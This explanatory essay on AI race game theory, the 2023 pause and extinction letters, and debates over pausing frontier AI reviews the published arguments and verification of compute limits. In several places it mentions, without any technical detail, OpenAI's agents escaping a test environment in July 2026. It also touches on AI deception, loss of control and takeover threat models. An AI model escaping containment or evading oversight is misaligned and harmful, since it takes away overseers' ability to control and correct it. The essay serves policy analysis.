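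A regulator may also not know how risky the technology is. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) tested pledges as an alternative to regulation. Two teams can pledge in advance to work safely, and the pledge binds them only if both accept. If one team breaks it, either the other team or an outside institution slows the cheater down. A team that punishes a cheater also loses some speed. Teams that refuse to pledge can work unsafely without penalty.

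With the same speeds, costs and prize as before, these pledges produced more safety in the middle range than penalties alone, and they did not suppress useful risk-taking when the danger was low. Teams that pledge work unsafely when another team refuses to pledge, so refusing gives no speed advantage. That response is tolerable if recklessness mainly hurts the reckless team, but it would be a terrible policy if one team's mistake could kill everyone. The model also relies on effective penalties, which the Asilomar principles of 2017 lacked.

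### What makes companies likelier to cooperate

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield took a less mathematical approach in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argued that many AI companies would like to be more careful than competition allows. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), companies end up investing less in safety than they would like while keeping roughly the same positions in the race. The same happens to the two teams in the 2013 model.

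Askell, Brundage and Hadfield identify five factors that make cooperation likelier. One is trust that the others will cooperate. The other four concern the possible outcomes:

- Shared upside: companies gain more when they all cooperate.
- Low exposure: a company loses less if it cooperates and its rivals do not.
- Low advantage: a company gains less by exploiting its rivals' restraint.
- Shared downside: everyone is worse off if nobody cooperates.

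Each of the four corresponds to a payoff in the stag hunt described earlier. In that game, a side should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do so. Raising the payoff for joint restraint by one point, or lowering the payoff for racing alone by one point, reduces that threshold to 33%. Raising the payoff for being left behind, or lowering the payoff for a joint race, has the same effect with a change of only half a point. With these numbers, protecting a cautious company from losses therefore requires half as large a change in payoff as rewarding cooperation does.

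The paper recommends correcting false beliefs about how competitive AI development has to be, collaborating on shared research problems, opening development to outside oversight, and rewarding companies that meet high safety standards. Oversight can build trust and make it harder to profit from secretly cutting corners. The list of factors does not show how strong each one is in the real industry. A company may also still doubt that its rivals will accept the same oversight.

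### Conclusions that depend on the assumptions

Most of these models assume one winner and a large prize. In Han's model of a long race, the pressure to cut corners falls when developers can earn steadily along the way. Models that focus on the winner can also miss some of the danger. When Emery-Xu and colleagues assumed that the loser's tests could contribute to a disaster too, both sides took fewer precautions, because each received only part of the benefit of its own care.

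The players in these models also know what winning is worth, unlike real governments. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that governments may overestimate the benefits of winning. The technology may also be less predictable than they think. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a country that races while an equally capable rival pauses wins about 82% of the time if uncertainty about the technology is set at 0.1, but only 54% if it is set at 1. A government that is too confident in its forecasts of the technology could therefore accept a serious risk for almost no advantage.

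Another common assumption is that safety work slows development. It often does, but customers may prefer reliable systems, and accidents also cause delays, as when OpenAI stopped training after the July breach. If careful work prevents such interruptions, safety and speed conflict less than the models assume. Most of the models also include no way for rivals to monitor an agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds monitoring to a model of a race between two countries.

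The most robust result is that enmity between competitors often increases the risk and never reduces it in the 2013 model or in the models by Emery-Xu and Stafford and their colleagues. The finding that extra competitors increase the risk is a little less certain. It holds in Han's model and, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, in a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which a more fragmented industry devotes more of its resources to speed, but there are exceptions in the 2013 model. Claims that secrecy is safer, or that a close race is more dangerous, are much less reliable because reasonable changes to the assumptions can reverse them.

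### People and language models in race games

The models also need assumptions about how people choose. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people choose, using volunteers recruited online. The main analysis included 338 of them. Pairs of players took the roles of competing companies. Unsafe work brought a larger immediate reward and advanced a company 1.5 steps instead of 1. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The leader won a prize of 100 but could then lose everything. The chance of losing rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

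With strong imitation of successful players, an evolutionary model predicts unsafe choices 98% of the time when the maximum risk is 60%, but only 2% of the time when it is 90%. The researchers predicted in advance that groups of people facing these two risks would also behave differently, but found no significant difference. Contrary to their expectations, people's general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. A version of the model with much weaker imitation fitted the results better. Sharp boundaries like Han's 33% and 78% are therefore unlikely to describe how real people behave.

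When the researchers looked for other patterns, they found that players were more likely to choose unsafe work if their rival had just done so. The odds were about 1.8 times as high when the race was level and the player had just worked safely. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Among pairs who had both just worked safely, being behind was linked to more unsafe choices, but the link was barely statistically significant in one analysis and not significant in another. Every player had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much of the recklessness came from competition. It also did not include any danger to other people.

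Some researchers use language models as substitutes for people in such games. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven models play the same race as people. In the first five rounds, people chose unsafe work 56% of the time, compared with 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 33% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The researchers sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play. People's choices covered all eleven, while Claude Opus 5's covered two.

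The choice of model could therefore decide whether a simulated race looks safe or reckless. A model may also play the game without understanding it. Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the race only 22% of the time. When they replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q, changing the story around the game changed how the model played only when P meant safe.

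## The 2023 open letters and how they were received

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Microsoft and Google hurried to release their own chatbots. On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, the most capable model then available to the public. Two weeks later the Future of Life Institute, which had coordinated the 2017 Asilomar principles, asked the whole industry to stop training anything more powerful.

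### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute released *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 28 March 2023, though the letter is dated 22 March. It called on all AI laboratories to immediately pause, for at least six months, "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4". The pause was to be public and verifiable and include "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium.

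During the pause, companies and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols for advanced AI, and outside auditors would check that developers followed them. The protocols had to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers would also help policymakers set up new regulators, track large pools of computing power, make companies liable for harm and fund safety research. Other AI research could continue, and companies could keep selling their existing models, including GPT-4.

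To support its case, the institute cited OpenAI's recent statement that "at some point" developers might need to get independent review before training new systems and agree on limits to the growth of training compute. The institute replied, "That point is now."

The letter called for a pause of at least six months. It also set a more demanding condition, that developers should build powerful AI only once people were confident that its effects would be positive and its risks manageable. Taken literally, that condition could have extended the pause for years, but the institute did not propose who would judge when developers had met it.

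### Who signed, and why

According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter after consulting several experts, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Both signed, as did Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The letter had more than 2,000 signatures within three days and more than 30,000 within six months. The institute's website showed 31,810 in August 2026.

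VICE's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* reported that some of the first signatures were fake, including those of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist; and Xi Jinping, the Chinese president. The institute blamed an early leak on social media, which let people add names maliciously before the letter was ready to publish. It removed the fakes and stopped displaying new signatures until it had checked them. When VICE looked, the genuine signatories included employees of Google DeepMind and Microsoft but nobody from OpenAI.

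Some of the real signatories had doubts too. Emad Mostaque, who ran the AI company Stability AI, signed but then said that a six-month pause was probably not the best idea. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories about their reasons. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a pause when they signed. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. Most respondents did not expect an AI apocalypse, and many worried more about misinformation, lost jobs and the power of a few companies. They signed to get the attention of regulators and the public, or to give developers an excuse for being careful.

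The paper was a student project with a small, self-selected sample, so nobody can generalise from it to the other 30,000 signatories. But Musk gave a similar account at a conference that June, according to Fortune (2023). "I didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause", he said, but he had wanted to put his opinion on record.

### Objections and replies

The institute cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models, as its first evidence of AI's risks. Its listed authors were among the letter's angriest critics. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) complained that talk of "powerful digital minds" drew attention away from harm that companies were already doing. They pointed to exploited workers, data taken without permission, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration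 of power. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and hold them accountable for their products' output. Gebru also found it ironic that the institute wanted to stop successors to GPT-4 but not GPT-4 itself.

The institute replied that people could work on both kinds of harm, and that it had supported the European Union's AI Act and other rules for existing systems. Gebru and her colleagues exaggerated when they wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, since it called for legal liability and, as they acknowledged, for watermarks on synthetic media. They were right that the pause itself would not have helped anyone GPT-4 was already hurting. The two camps also had more in common than their quarrel suggested, since many of the signatories Struckman and Kupiec interviewed worried about the same present harms.

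LeCun and Andrew Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, thought the letter was too pessimistic about AI. *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)* records a public conversation that April in which LeCun called the proposal "a new wave of obscurantism" and compared it to the Ottoman Empire's suppression of the printing press. He wanted governments to regulate products, as they do with drugs and aircraft, but not research. Ng said that a pause would delay useful tools for education and healthcare, and that a law to enforce one would be "terrible innovation policy". Both believed that human-level AI was decades away, and LeCun compared designing safeguards for it to designing seatbelts for a car that did not exist.

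The institute had cited the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA as a precedent. Ng rejected the comparison because a virus could escape from a laboratory, whereas he saw no realistic risk of an AI escaping. He meant an AI that could outwit everyone who tried to contain it, so the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 does not refute him. But the escape counts against LeCun's distinction between products and research, because it happened during a test, which rules for products alone would not have covered.

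LeCun's point about seatbelts has held up better. In 2026, Amodei wrote that a pause in 2023 would have "made little sense", although he now wants to slow AI down. The models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a serious objection to the technical half of the institute's plan, but it matters less for the other half, since governments could have set up regulators and auditors without dangerous models to study.

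Other critics found the request too vague to carry out. Margaret Mitchell, who also co-wrote the Stochastic Parrots paper, told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). The institute answered that training compute was a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to all training runs above some threshold. But OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute, so its competitors would have had to guess the limit. The institute also asked for a verifiable pause without suggesting how to verify it.

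Critics also raised the problem of competition. In *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, the software engineering researcher Diomidis Spinellis objected that the threshold would mainly stop OpenAI, while other companies, including some where signatories worked, could use the time to catch up. Ng thought it impractical to ask companies and countries to slow down when they were competing so hard. The institute suspected that the companies would like a pause but felt unable to stop alone, and that a joint commitment would relieve the pressure. It also said that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, but this answer works only for a short pause, and the institute admitted that its proposals for governing AI would take longer than six months.

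### Yudkowsky's call for a halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about superintelligence for two decades, declined to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In an article for TIME on 29 March, he argued that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like current conditions, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die".

Yudkowsky argued that nobody knows how to make an AI care about people. In his view, an AI that did not care about them would use the world's resources, including the matter in human bodies, for something else, and people could not win a fight against something far more intelligent. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but he argued that nobody would survive the first failure with such an AI. AI research had taken more than 60 years to reach the capabilities of 2023, and he thought making superhuman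 AI safe could easily take half as long, so a six-month pause would achieve almost nothing.

He proposed an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Governments would shut down large clusters of AI chips, track every AI chip sold, and cap the computing power used for training, lowering the cap as algorithms became more efficient. He argued that members of the agreement should be willing to destroy a forbidden data centre in a non-member country with an airstrike, and that nuclear-armed members should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large training runs.

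Some readers took this as a call for violence, or even for nuclear strikes. In notes added over the next two days, Yudkowsky replied that force ultimately backs every law and treaty, and that it was more honest to say so. He meant that a coalition should bomb a rogue data centre with conventional weapons, even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation, and should announce this in advance to prevent miscalculation. He did not want anyone to use nuclear weapons first. He conceded that treaties normally bind only the countries that sign them, but cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent for attacking a country that had not signed. He did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

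Unlike the institute, Yudkowsky addressed how to enforce a pause and what to do about better algorithms. However, he is willing to risk nuclear war because he is nearly certain that the alternative is extinction. A government that put the chance of extinction at 10% would have to consider how much an airstrike would raise the risk of nuclear war, and might reasonably decide against the strike.

### The one-sentence statement of May 2023

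On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement that called reducing the risk of human extinction from AI "a global priority", along with dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the heads of three leading AI companies: Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Bengio and Russell signed again. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, also signed; he had just left Google and could now speak freely. Musk, Wozniak and Meta's leaders did not sign.

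The centre deliberately left any remedy out of its statement. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, said that a longer text could bury the main message and that "people might object to small details" (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*). He hoped the statement would prompt others to think about policy. The centre also said in a preamble that experts found it hard to raise the most severe risks in public, and that a short statement would make this easier (quoted in DW, 2023, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*).

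Brevity also made it easier for company leaders to sign. Altman had criticised the March letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". The new statement had even less detail, as Meyer pointed out, but it did not mention a pause. Meyer suspected that company leaders liked it because it made their technology sound powerful and committed them to nothing. That may be part of the explanation. A more charitable one is that, in a race, a leader who sincerely feared AI could still refuse to slow down before competitors did, and the statement did not require anyone to slow down first.

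Emily Bender, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", again objected that people should worry about the "real harms" companies were causing. The Center for AI Safety replied in its *AI Safety Newsletter #9* that some remedies would help with both problems. It endorsed proposals from AI ethics researchers to make developers legally liable for harm and to let humans override an AI's decisions.

### What followed

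No company paused. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time, but he did not present this as a response to the letter. Google spent part of the six months training Gemini Ultra, which it announced in December 2023, saying it beat GPT-4 on most standard tests. Musk started his own AI company, xAI, in July, and Dan Hendrycks became its safety adviser, according to TIME (*Dan Hendrycks*). In *The Pause Letter*, the Future of Life Institute's one-year review, Aguirre (2024) acknowledged that the companies had "if anything" sped up.

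The neuroethicist Peter Reiner, an early signatory, told Struckman and Kupiec that the letter had probably made companies somewhat more cautious, though he admitted this was impossible to know. The heavy investment that followed suggests that any effect was small.

Politicians took up the subject, in some cases in direct response to the two texts. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, cited the March letter when it urged governments to adopt its AI ethics principles faster. In April, 12 members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act distanced themselves from the letter's more alarming claims but agreed with its main message that AI needed political attention. They also called for a world summit. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, shared the May statement online and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this".

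Other events often credited to the letters have a weaker connection to them. Aguirre's review lists the AI Act among the developments of the following year, but the European Commission had proposed it in 2021. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter noted that the White House press secretary laughed at a question about extinction, and that the government later called for research on existential risk from AI. But the research plan containing that call came out a week before the May statement, so the statement cannot have prompted it. Aguirre also lists President Biden's executive order on AI and Britain's summit at Bletchley Park, both in autumn 2023. The letters may have helped bring these about, but ChatGPT had already made AI a political issue, and Sunak had met the heads of the leading AI companies before the May statement.

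The letters' clearest effect was to make fears about AI respectable. In an interview that AIPressRoom republished that September, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that the March letter had mainly aimed to make people feel "safe expressing these concerns". He considered this a success, but was disappointed that companies had not slowed down and that the United States had no meaningful regulation. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the March letter, said more bluntly in the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) that he saw "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action".

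## Would a pause make AI safer?

No company paused in 2023, so nobody can measure what a six-month pause would have achieved. The debate relies on models, comparisons and indirect evidence. Some of the arguments made in 2023 have become stronger or weaker as AI has changed.

### What researchers would do with the time

A pause reduces the danger from the next model only if people use the time to learn how to control it or prepare for it. Amodei says the problem with the idea was always "what would you do with the extra time?" He thinks there is now a good answer, because researchers can study deception, cheating and cyberattacks in current models, which he calls "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes they could greatly reduce the risk if a slowdown gave them another year or two before models reach critical capabilities. His judgment of the idea as it stood in 2023 deserves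 some caution, since his own company would have had to stop.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also expects researchers to learn most from the most advanced systems. Once a superintelligence is ready to use, they could test it under controlled conditions and perhaps get its help. Bostrom assumes that safety progress would then be very rapid for some weeks or months, fast for about another year, and slower once the easier problems are solved. He therefore tends to favour developing quickly and pausing briefly just before full deployment ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). But a developer that has just built a superintelligence will be under the greatest pressure to use it. The system may also leave the test environment, as OpenAI's agents showed in July 2026.

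Others thought the time was already valuable in 2023. In *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, Bensinger (2023) agreed with the researcher David Manheim that large training runs needed to pause and that "we absolutely cannot delay responding". Both wanted an agreement among countries and international companies. Such agreements take years to negotiate, so if governments had started in 2023 on the coordination that Amodei now wants, a slowdown would be easier to arrange today.

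Nobody has measured how much safer a year of research makes AI. In an illustrative scenario by Gan, a company uses half its computing power to make models more capable and 5% for safety. A year of safety research at that rate cuts the danger at every later level of capability by 64%. Quadrupling the computing power for safety makes researchers learn only 1.5 times as fast, so a company could not easily make up for lost time by giving safety more computing power. Existing models stay in use during a pause and continue to pose some danger.

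### Computing power that builds up

A pause could also create risks later through a compute overhang, which is computing power that builds up unused during a pause and allows a sudden jump in capability when it ends. If the industry's computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, developers would have four times as much after a one-year pause. They could then skip several intermediate models and miss the warnings that those models' failures would have given.

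Gan assumes that four times the computing power only doubles the pace of research, which also needs ideas and experiments that take time. In the scenario, AI takes 18 months to progress from automating the engineering of AI systems to surpassing human experts in every field. If developers pause for a year at the start, Gan's equations imply that the same progress then takes about 11 months, so the pause delays the end point by only about five months.

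Each level of capability arrives later than it would have without the pause, so safety researchers gain some time overall, but they have less time between one level and the next. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on whether they mostly need more total time or more time with each new generation of models.

The fourfold jump happens only if companies keep adding chips at the usual rate during the pause and are allowed to use all of them as soon as it ends. An agreement could restrict new data centres as well as training. Nora Belrose, then a researcher at the nonprofit AI lab EleutherAI, pointed out in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that most proposals at the time left hardware out. Chips are politically harder to restrict because people also use them for games, science and ordinary business.

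Companies might also buy fewer chips during a pause. Belrose calculated that the computing power a dollar buys had doubled every 2.5 years, which would make AI systems at least 16 times faster after a ten-year pause. That rate is only about a third per year, so most of Gan's fourfold growth must come from spending on more chips. Companies would have less reason to spend if they could not train new models, though they would still need chips to serve customers.

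Finally, regulators could raise the permitted amount of computing power in steps. Belrose agreed that this would help but doubted that governments would manage it, because countries outside the pause would be catching up and political pressure would build to lift the restrictions all at once. So the overhang is a serious objection to a long pause that covers only training and ends abruptly, but a much weaker one to a short pause that also limits new data centres and ends in stages.

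### Whether rivals would take the lead

In the United States, the objection that less careful rivals would overtake a paused developer is mostly about China. Its force depends on how far behind Chinese developers are.

Recent estimates of China's lag in AI range from three to nine months. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measured how long open-weight models, which anyone can download, took to match earlier scores of the best proprietary models. On 3 December the best Chinese open model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, while Amazon's Ergo, an American one, was 177 days behind. A Mozilla report put the Chinese lag at about four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, and in July Finke estimated seven. Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warned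 in late November that the gap could reach nine months. Chinese companies face export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers.

These figures cover only released models, so they miss any that either side is keeping private. Distillation also makes them harder to interpret, because a company that copies a rival's abilities this way can match its scores without being able to make the next advance alone.

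For the same reason, a lead may last longer than its length in months suggests. In Gan's scenario, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because it has less and less left to copy. Gan took the 12 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the model to it, so the figure is not independent evidence. The catch-up time in the model depends heavily on chips. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months.

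Gan also finds that some rules can raise the risk for the world while lowering it for a country that adopts them alone. If the leader slows down late in the race, the follower can catch up when both have very powerful AI.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against the opposite of a pause, speeding up to win. They accept for the sake of argument that the winner could dominate everyone else, but still conclude that racing is in nobody's interest. They warn that people could lose control of AI, or that a small group could use an obedient AI to seize power. A country that expected to lose might start a war to stop its rival. Repeated disruption could bring down institutions, and competition could force people to gradually hand over control to AI. These dangers depend on different assumptions, so a government that doubts one of them still has to consider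 the others. Racing also makes a rival more likely to race. They concede that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible.

This is a good argument against a sprint, but it does not show that one country should stop alone. A government can also continue at its present speed while it negotiates, or give up part of its lead to gain time for safety work. With a lead of three to nine months, it could gain weeks or months this way. The year or two that Amodei wants would probably require China's cooperation, and even then the time to respond to a secret advance would shrink as computing power grew.

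### The case that a pause would backfire

In a September 2023 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, Belrose went further than most critics and argued that a pause would make a catastrophe more likely. Her main concern was alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Researchers try a method, see how the model misbehaves and correct it. A pause in 2023 would have limited them to GPT-4 and weaker models, which she thought they could already align fairly well.

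Belrose cited the years before 2020 as evidence, when researchers had no general-purpose models to study. They worked on theory, philosophical arguments and toy experiments, and she thought very little of it had proved useful. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the field was far smaller then and researchers in a 2023 pause would have had GPT-4 to study.

Belrose was also optimistic about training. Developers can inspect and change every number inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a brain. She argued that training would almost surely make an AI less likely to secretly plan to kill people, because such a plan does not help it earn good ratings. Commenters replied that training shows only how a model behaves in situations like those it was trained on. One doubted that researchers could distinguish a model that would behave well in any reasonable setting from one that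 would turn against people outside those situations. Belrose agreed that this was the central question, and thought language models had so far carried good behaviour over to new situations quite well.

The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 showed that their good behaviour had not carried over reliably, which supports the case for a pause. But researchers could not have discovered this failure in GPT-4, so the escape also supports Belrose's view that researchers learn from stronger models.

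Belrose's second argument was that a pause could cause a sudden jump in capability by creating an overhang. She believed that almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI came from such jumps, because they leave people no time to correct mistakes, and she expected progress to be gradual without a pause. But the acceleration that Amodei described began in the summer of 2026 without one. If gradual progress is no longer the default, her concern about feedback becomes a reason to slow down.

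She also distinguished the ideal pause from the one governments would actually adopt. She expected illegal labs to rent computers abroad and the least cautious researchers to work remotely for foreign companies. She also expected officials to delay safety research while checking whether it could make AI more capable, and companies operating legally to look for loopholes in the definition of a frontier model.

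One critic answered that a pause was meant as a stop-gap on the way to stronger international regulation. Belrose replied that calling it a stop-gap did not mean the regulation would follow, and that supporters had to say whether a pause would still be better than nothing without it. A pause by a single country could well be no better than nothing. Manheim and Bensinger avoided this problem by asking for a multilateral agreement, but Belrose thought one very unlikely.

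Bostrom also warns that if governments pause too early and the pause seems to achieve nothing, people may refuse to pause later, when it would do more good.

### The cost of waiting

About 170,000 people die every day, as Bostrom notes, or some 62 million a year. If superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths, even a short delay would lead to a great many avoidable deaths. It would also delay economic growth. Two attempts to weigh such benefits against the risk of extinction reach very different answers depending on their assumptions.

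In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones considers a case in which AI raises incomes by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of human extinction for each year of use. He values a year of life at about six times what a person consumes in a year, based on American estimates of what people will pay to reduce their risk of dying. At first, using AI for another year is worthwhile because the expected loss is 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of one year's, and the gain is 10%. As people get richer, money matters less to them compared with staying alive. They should stop using AI once a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

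If the value of extra income falls slowly (Jones uses a logarithm), people should stop using the AI after 40 years. By then they are 55 times richer but have accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, the loss is 12% from the start and they should not use the AI at all. If extra income loses its value faster, even the 1% risk is worth taking for only about four and a half years.

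In a second version, people face the whole risk at once. Jones calculates the highest chance of extinction worth accepting, first if AI only raises growth from 2% to 10% a year, and then if it also halves the death rate.

| How quickly extra income loses its value | AI raises growth only | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly (risk aversion of 1.01) | 35% | 57% |
| Faster (risk aversion of 2) | 4.9% | 29% |
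| Faster still (risk aversion of 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Wealth alone justifies little risk in the lower two rows, because people who are already comfortable gain little from more of it. Longer lives justify much more risk. Jones leaves out safety research, so his model can help decide whether to use AI but not whether to wait until it is safer. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds the option of pausing. A correction to its code in August 2025 showed that some pause was best in certain cases.

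In his paper on waiting to launch superintelligence, Bostrom assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by keeping everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching gives people longer lives on average as long as the risk of extinction is below 97%, because (1 − risk) × 1,400 is then more than 40. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

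The option to wait changes the answer. Suppose launching superintelligence now carries a 20% risk of death, and safety research reduces that risk by a tenth each year. Waiting a year would cut the risk by two percentage points. But about 2.5% of people would die during that year, and four fifths of them would have survived a launch, so waiting would also lose about 2% of people. Because the gain and loss are nearly equal, the best wait is eight months. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the waiting times below, and the last column follows from its assumptions.

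| Yearly reduction in risk | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Best wait if it starts at 50% | Risk at which to stop waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 69% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

In the second row, people should launch even with nearly a one-in-five chance of killing everyone. Many readers will find this absurd. The result arises mainly because Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, and anyone who gives them much weight should wait far longer. In a reply to readers, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that counting only living people was the correct stance, or the one he would endorse all things considered.

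The calculation also assumes that death rates fall as soon as the AI is launched. But new treatments need clinical trials, which take years. If trials are the bottleneck in medicine, a one-year pause in frontier AI would delay cures by less than a year, particularly if researchers could keep using existing models. Bostrom accepts that if medicine could soon slow ageing without superintelligence, it might make sense to wait 50 years.

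### Who would enforce it

Somebody has to enforce a pause, and the enforcers would gain power. Belrose opposes even a pause that every country joins, because she thinks the global institutions it would require would create an unacceptable risk of permanent tyranny. Bostrom worries that governments would exempt national security work, which would move AI development from companies to the military and make a coup easier. He also fears that a brief moratorium could become a permanent ban.

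The surveillance a pause needs depends on how long it lasts. As long as frontier training requires huge data centres, inspectors can leave ordinary computers alone. But Belrose expected training hardware to become cheaper and smaller, so governments would have to watch more people to enforce the same rule. In Bostrom's extreme case, a pause lasts until superintelligence can run on consumer hardware, and nobody can govern it.

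A race also concentrates power, since whoever controlled the first superintelligence could have far more power than any data-centre inspector. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count this among the catastrophes that racing makes more likely. The fear of tyranny is therefore a reason to keep a pause short and the inspectors' authority narrow, but it is not clearly a reason to reject a pause.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, would focus on reforming institutions and improving resilience, which they call the most neglected defence, rather than on slowing AI down. They consider advanced AI transformative but expect people and organisations to change more slowly than the technology, which limits how fast AI can transform society. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available whatever happens. In their view, some of the industry's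 strongest critics concentrate on slowing AI because they share its leaders' belief that superintelligence would overcome the limits on how fast society changes. They agree that slowing change "can buy valuable time", but object to protecting the status quo for its own sake, as when people resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

They also doubt that AI can yet do open-ended research. They had frontier agents write research papers, which expert reviewers clearly rejected. This is only partly reassuring, because AI has improved quickly at tasks whose results are easy to check, and these include much of the work of building AI, such as getting software to run or making training faster.

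Resilience is most useful against harm that people can recover from, such as cyberattacks or lost jobs. It would do much less against a superintelligence that nobody could control. Reforming institutions takes years, so people who favour resilience also have a reason to want slower progress.

### Facts and values

Many of these disagreements are about facts, and better evidence could narrow them. AI companies could record how quickly their researchers find and fix dangerous behaviour in an existing model, and whether progress slows until a stronger model arrives and then picks up again. This would test the claims of Amodei, Bostrom and Belrose about where safety progress comes from. Analysts can track chip production and how far behind China is. It is harder to predict whether China would show restraint if its rivals did, and governments may not find out unless they make China an offer.

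Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same forecasts. Suppose AI carried a one-off 10% risk of extinction and would speed up economic growth but not lengthen lives. In Jones's model, someone for whom extra income loses its value slowly should accept that risk, while someone for whom it loses value faster (a risk aversion of 2) should refuse it. No experiment can show which of them is right, or how much weight to give people who have not been born. The argument about tyranny depends partly on how likely a pause is to produce a dictatorship, which is a question of fact, and partly on whether a small chance of permanent dictatorship is worse than a small chance of extinction, which is a value judgment.

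People can also agree on a policy for different reasons. In one of Bostrom's examples, the best wait is eight months if safety research reduces the risk by a tenth each year. The best wait rises to 2.6 years if research halves the risk each year. It also rises to 2.6 years if research still reduces the risk by a tenth each year but people care 3% less about each successive year of the future. Evidence that safety research was going slowly could change the minds of people who support the longer wait because they expect fast progress, but those who support it because they care less about later years already assume slow progress.

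## Checking limits on chips and training runs

Rivals are unlikely to hold back for long unless each can see that the other is doing the same. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, points out that countries may refuse even to regulate their own companies without such evidence. Verification means checking that another party is keeping an agreement. The 2023 open letter did not specify how to verify a pause. Researchers have since proposed many methods, most of which start with computer chips.

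### Why chips are easier to check than ideas

Algorithms and data are files that people can copy and store almost anywhere, but computing power comes from physical equipment. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also considered tracking electricity, but electricity has so many other uses that inspectors would have to intrude on much more of the economy.

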